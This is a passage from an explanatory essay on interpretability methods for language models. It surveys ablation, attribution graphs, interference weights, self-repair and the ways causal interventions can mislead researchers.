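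They then ablated these units in ten models and, for comparison, an equal number of randomly chosen units. The table shows average scores on three sets of language tests for four of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the selected 1% | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |

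The localiser picked units that affect performance. In Gemma-2B, ablating 0.125 percent of units lowered the score to 45.4 when the localiser chose them, but only to 69.5 when they were chosen at random. Ablating a random 1 percent lowered the same model's score by nine points, perhaps because one of the three random draws included a few critical units.

It is less clear that the selected units are specialised for language. After these units were ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can no longer perform any task posed in words, whereas damage to the language areas in people can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. The experiment therefore shows that these units are important, but it can't show that they serve only language.

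The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating the reasoning units lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.3 to 32.1 percent, while ablating random units raised it slightly to 41.6. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ablating the reasoning units had almost the same effect as ablating random ones.

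Two members of that team later contributed to a larger study that found less support for the method. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion weights. Ablating the units that the localisers ranked highest did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random units or the lowest-ranked ones. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Ablating the arithmetic units even harmed performance on theory of mind more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

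One reason may be that comparing two conditions cancels out whatever they share. A unit that recognises digits responds equally to hard and easy sums, so it ranks low, but the model can't do either kind of sum without it. The language localiser compares sentences with lists of non-words. These differ in nearly everything a language model does with text, so much less cancels out. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using a wider range of examples. This would help find units that respond only to certain kinds of problem, but not units that every condition needs.

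In the most careful comparison so far, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used 67 grammatical contrasts, including subject-verb agreement, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Using half of the pairs, they selected the units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across seven models.

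| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The selected units mattered more in every version, but by a much smaller margin in the last two. The effect also varied between models. Ablating the selected 1 percent lowered Gemma-3-4B's score by 21 points and DeepSeek-7B's by less than one.

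Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the selection was reliable by repeating it on two separate halves of the sentences. Depending on the contrast, 63 to 95 percent of the selected units were the same in both halves. But contrasts with more consistent units did not have larger ablation effects (the correlation was 0.16 and not significant). A correlational finding can therefore replicate well without being a good guide to what the model uses.

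Other selections of units have done better. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports ablating units in Llama 3 that its analysis had identified as key to particular parts of speech. Ablating the key units for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 percent for random units. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2 and 4.1 percent.

These rankings help researchers decide which units to test first. They can fail badly, as the arithmetic localiser did, but a researcher who has the model's weights can check a ranking by ablating the units.

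### Attribution graphs

An ablation can show that a unit matters without showing how its effect reaches the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a way to trace the steps in between. Its attribution graphs show how features influence each other while a model processes a single prompt.

The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward parts of the model. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the feed-forward parts' output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to later layers along others. Substituting the transcoder for the original parts produces a replacement model built from features that people can often interpret.

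For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the activations. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

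where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from source to target through the model's weights. For example, a source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target, and one with activation 5 and a weight of −0.1 contributes −0.5. The target is active if the sum of all such contributions exceeds its threshold.

Each of these edges has a direction, unlike an edge in a correlation graph, and its sign shows whether the source excites or inhibits the target. Each edge can also be calculated from a single prompt, without statistics over many tokens. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

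One of their examples shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6. The last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98.

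The graph had correctly predicted which path would fail. The wrong answer also seems to make sense, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for the 9 made the model answer 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The graph predicted which parts would be affected better than it predicted the exact result.

### Interference weights

Reading the connections between features directly from the weights would give one graph for all prompts, but some of the large weights in it would connect features that are never active together. The direct weight between two features depends on how closely the direction in which one writes matches the direction in which the other reads. Millions of features share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so these directions cannot all be at right angles, and almost every pair of features has some weight between them.

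Interference weights are weights that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear example in a model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", this model should predict "E". The last token is "IN", and the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. The weight usually does little harm because the contributions of other paths outweigh it.

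Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel out. Turner and colleagues examined a feature that is active at line breaks in code. It distinguishes line breaks from other spaces through negative weights from the other kinds of space. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, which suggests that it tracks position, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects add up to a roughly constant value.

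To discount weights that are never used, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V^{*}_{st} = \frac{\mathrm{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathrm{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the direct weight from *s* to *t*, and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 to a target that is never active at the same token. The fraction is zero, so the adjusted weight is also zero. If the same feature has a weight of 0.5 to a second target, but always has activation 2 when that target is active, the adjusted weight is 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, a feature that predicts the names of games, many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment.

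The adjustment brings back some problems of correlation graphs. If two features are both active mainly in French texts, a tiny weight between them can look important. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with high adjusted values. The formula also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjusted weight is close to zero. A different collection of texts would also give different adjusted weights.

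Turner and colleagues used a more direct test: they removed a weight and measured whether the model's predictions got worse. Doing this for every weight takes too much computation, even in a tiny model, so they also used a faster estimate of how much each weight changes the output. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70 percent with the least estimated effect raised perplexity by only about 1 percent, and removing 85 percent raised it by about 7 percent. Choosing weights by estimated effect worked far better than removing the smallest ones.

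Even so, 15 percent of 331 million weights is about 50 million, far more than the original model had. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved the predictions at least slightly. Discarding interference makes the weights easier to read, but it does not reduce even this tiny model to a simple diagram.

Both the adjusted weights and the estimated effects depend on which features are active in ordinary text. A weight determines how one feature would affect another if the first were active, but researchers can only learn how often the first is active by observation. So statistics of recorded activity remain useful even when researchers know every weight.

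### Whether the graph matches the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. The replacement model using it had the same most probable next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original model was at least 80 percent confident.

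The replacement model used for attribution graphs reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because it includes corrections for each prompt. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the two models work by the same mechanisms. Dynamic causal modelling has a similar weakness, since a circuit with the wrong wiring can still fit a brain scan.

Interventions on the original model provide a better check. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the effect on later ones. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph, so the graph is a good but imperfect guide to which features affect which. When the researchers made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted sizes eventually became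 very inaccurate.

Some of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's design. When an analogy asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps, which made the graph much shorter but hid the interaction between the features. If the original model does work that way, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, even if it is right about which features matter.

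Freezing the attention pattern leaves another gap, because the graph can then show that information moved from one token to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to attention patterns, which it explains through interactions between features.

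## Where interventions on artificial networks mislead

A researcher can intervene on every part of a system and still not learn how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it works.

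### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording forced each of the chip's 3,510 transistors to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors (as published) |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
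| None | 1,565 |

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that have nothing to do with any particular game. If only Donkey Kong needs a certain operation to start, the transistors that perform it will look specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from results like those in the third row that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors seem specific to one game.

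The causal results are correct, since the games do fail. But they leave out everything between the transistor and the game, such as the registers that store numbers, the circuit that does arithmetic, and the cycle of reading and executing instructions. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, so that each failure pointed to one function.

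Methods based on recordings did little better. Some transistors strongly tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Nearly half of the lesions stopped every game, because the chip has little redundancy. Language models present the opposite problem. They usually tolerate the loss of a few random units, so a component in constant use can seem unused when a researcher ablates it.

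### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this problem in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a player plays. For each attention layer, which draws on earlier tokens, they measured two effects on the score of the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt.

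For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these responses together offset about 70 percent of the loss.

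McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training. An earlier explanation was that dropout might cause the effect by teaching a network to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads, the units that operate in parallel within an attention layer, in several families of models. Self-repair was common but incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

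They attribute possibly 30 percent of the repair to normalisation, which involves no backup at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by the stream's overall size leaves everything else slightly larger. If *S* and *S′* are the sizes before and after the ablation, the score changes by

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times \text{original score} + \frac{S}{S'}\times \text{change in the head's direct effect}$$

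Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks enough that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems repaired, although no other component has responded.

### Backups or counterweights

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of this prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' scores, which was 2.57. Ablating all three heads changed this difference by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. The paper describes these eight as dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail.

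Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair doesn't require anything to become active. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first adds. Together the units contribute 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.9 instead of 3. This looks like 70 percent self-repair, even though the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

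To tell the two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the effect on the judgement. The team moved these units step by step from their normal values towards their values on the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then respond abruptly, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change.

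The responses were close to linear. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main units. Lines fitted to three strengths of intervention predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. But the 81 were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion working against the main units could be quite different elsewhere.

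Opposition between components also seems to be common without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the heads that Gong and colleagues studied. But Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights among the heads of that circuit, so the dispute over GPT-2 remains open.

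An ablation correctly measures how much the output changes when a component is missing, but not how much the component contributes when it is present.

Brains also compensate for damage, but the monkeys with prefrontal damage recovered over weeks, whereas a language model compensates within a single run. AI researchers can therefore prevent compensation in a way neuroscientists can't, by repeating the ablation with the later components held at their original values. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had identified as backups, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

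### Why testing units one by one is not enough

Two units interact when the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and backups are one example. Each row of the table shows a different rule for combining units *a* and *b*, and under every rule the network outputs 1 when both are on.

| Rule | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Sum | Loss without both |
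|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units are necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who tested only single units would conclude from the second row that neither unit matters, and from the third that each unit is responsible for the whole output. In GPT-2, ablating the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

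Disabling units in pairs would reveal when either of two units is enough, but if any one of three is enough, every pair still looks unimportant. To be sure of finding all interactions, a researcher would have to test every subset. Twenty units have 2²⁰ subsets, or about one million. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, far too many for any computer to test.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of components already known to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the known set in place and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is removed. This takes two runs per head for a given text, and the difference between the two effects includes interactions of every order between that head and the known set.

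The method scored 0.94 at finding the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues did similar damage by removing other sets of three heads, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting a general reaction to damage. But it can't find interactions among components that nobody suspected.

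### Activations that never occur naturally

An ablation or a patch can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal, because zero may be an extreme value for that unit. Suppose its activation is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, so the neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero moves it twice as far from neutral as a false statement would, which is a strong push towards "false". Using the unit's average can also fail, since a unit that is always 1 or −1 can have an average of 0, a value it never takes.

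Patching uses values that the network produced, but it can combine them in ways the network never does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Patching the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on real networks, and all three produced activations outside the natural distribution.

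When an intervention puts a network in a state it doesn't normally reach, the difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it is a problem if the new state activates a pathway that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small network that chooses between classes A and B, with three units in its second layer. Inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit, inputs from class B activate none, and the third unit is always silent. They added the average difference between the two classes to the activations for a class B input, which is a standard way to test whether a direction represents the class.

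The network's answer changed to A, as a researcher would hope, but for one of the two class B inputs, the entire effect came from the third unit. The experiment revealed nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen could switch them off, so they knew which interventions had depended on the pathways.

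In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of the distance between altered and natural activations did worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later units. They repeated each intervention while keeping these units within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. On the same scale as before, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in some of those cases, but no version handled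 them reliably.

Checking the size of the altered activations can still help rule out gross disruption. The 2026 paper *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that its interventions left activations at 0.91 to 1.10 times their original size, which is about the same as the natural variation between prompts. The model therefore probably didn't just break down, but this check can't rule out a hidden pathway.

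Interventions on brains can create unusual states too. For example, silencing the mouse prefrontal cortex changed the rhythm of the remaining spikes. Such states are harder to recognise in brains than in artificial networks, because neuroscientists can record only part of the brain.

### Patching a direction

Researchers often test a feature by patching activations along one direction and leaving the rest unchanged. They may choose the direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't use it.

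Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, giving hidden units (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second, which the network never uses.

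Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that disappeared. A value above 100 percent means that the preference reversed on average.

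| What they patched | Effect | Effect without the part that cannot reach the output |
|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | not applicable |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, even though patching the entire layer had almost none. Most of this effect depended on a component of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without the corresponding component.

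In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network supports part of this objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one, just as rotating the residual stream can create or remove a hub. They argue that such a rotation would be less natural in GPT-2 because it would have to mix separate components of the model. Failing their test therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. But when intervening on one direction has a much larger effect than intervening on the whole layer, a researcher should at least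 explain why before calling that direction the model's own representation.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. The share was about 30 percent in one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but they deliberately kept that search away from the directions that normally carry the information. They also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than in feed-forward layers, and their check can miss unnatural combinations of values that are individually normal. The low figure suggests that the problem is rare in ordinary patching of the residual stream, but it may not hold for every search for a direction.

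### Several explanations for one network

Even with perfect interventions, more than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found four ways in which an explanation can fail to be unique:

- Several circuits reproduce the network's behaviour.
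- One circuit has several interpretations.
- Several algorithms match the network's response to interventions.
- One algorithm matches different parts of the network.

The second problem can arise with a single unit. Suppose a unit is on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the unit computes "and". If "on" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". No intervention on this unit can show which is correct, because both describe the same behaviour. A researcher has to look elsewhere in the network to find out what "on" means.

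Small networks trained on logical functions may be unusually ambiguous, and Méloux and colleagues don't show how many rival explanations a large language model has. But their result shows that passing the usual causal tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one.

The third and fourth problems concern causal abstraction, the standard way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher maps activations to the algorithm's variables, changes the activations that stand for one variable, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Even a network with random weights can pass the test. A sufficiently powerful map can perform the algorithm's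 computation itself, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network never learned.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do, so the restriction seems reasonable for now. But linearity is an assumption about how models store information, and Sutter and colleagues point out that without it researchers have no principled way to decide how complex the maps can be. Neuroscientists also tend to use linear maps when they relate brain activity to the features of a computer model, and they disagree about whether these maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

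### Stronger tests

Some of these problems are fairly easy to remedy. Replacing an activation with values from many other inputs avoids the worst effects of setting it to zero, and varying the strength of the change shows whether the response is gradual. Researchers can also compare their chosen components with others that do similar damage, as Gong and colleagues did.

Combining several kinds of intervention helps because each is vulnerable to different errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A dormant pathway like the one in Makelov and colleagues' small network could pass the patching test, but ablating it would have no effect because it is already inactive. Self-repair can make a genuine component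 fail the ablation test, so a component that fails should be retested with the later components held fixed.

Researchers can also restrict the search. Grant and colleagues penalised directions that produced unnatural activations, which brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. Liu and Chen applied a similar penalty to the later layers of GPT-2. This cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. But when they kept the search away from the genuine directions, the penalty did not remove the false successes. A penalised search can therefore still appear to confirm a hypothesis that directs researchers to the wrong place.

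Predictions on new inputs are therefore especially valuable, provided that the inputs differ in ways that matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. Suppose a model solves half of the examples by one route and half by another. When the effects are averaged over all the examples, each route seems responsible for half of the model's success, although no example uses both. The paper's method groups examples that the model seems to process in similar ways, then finds a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether each circuit works better on its own group than on the others.
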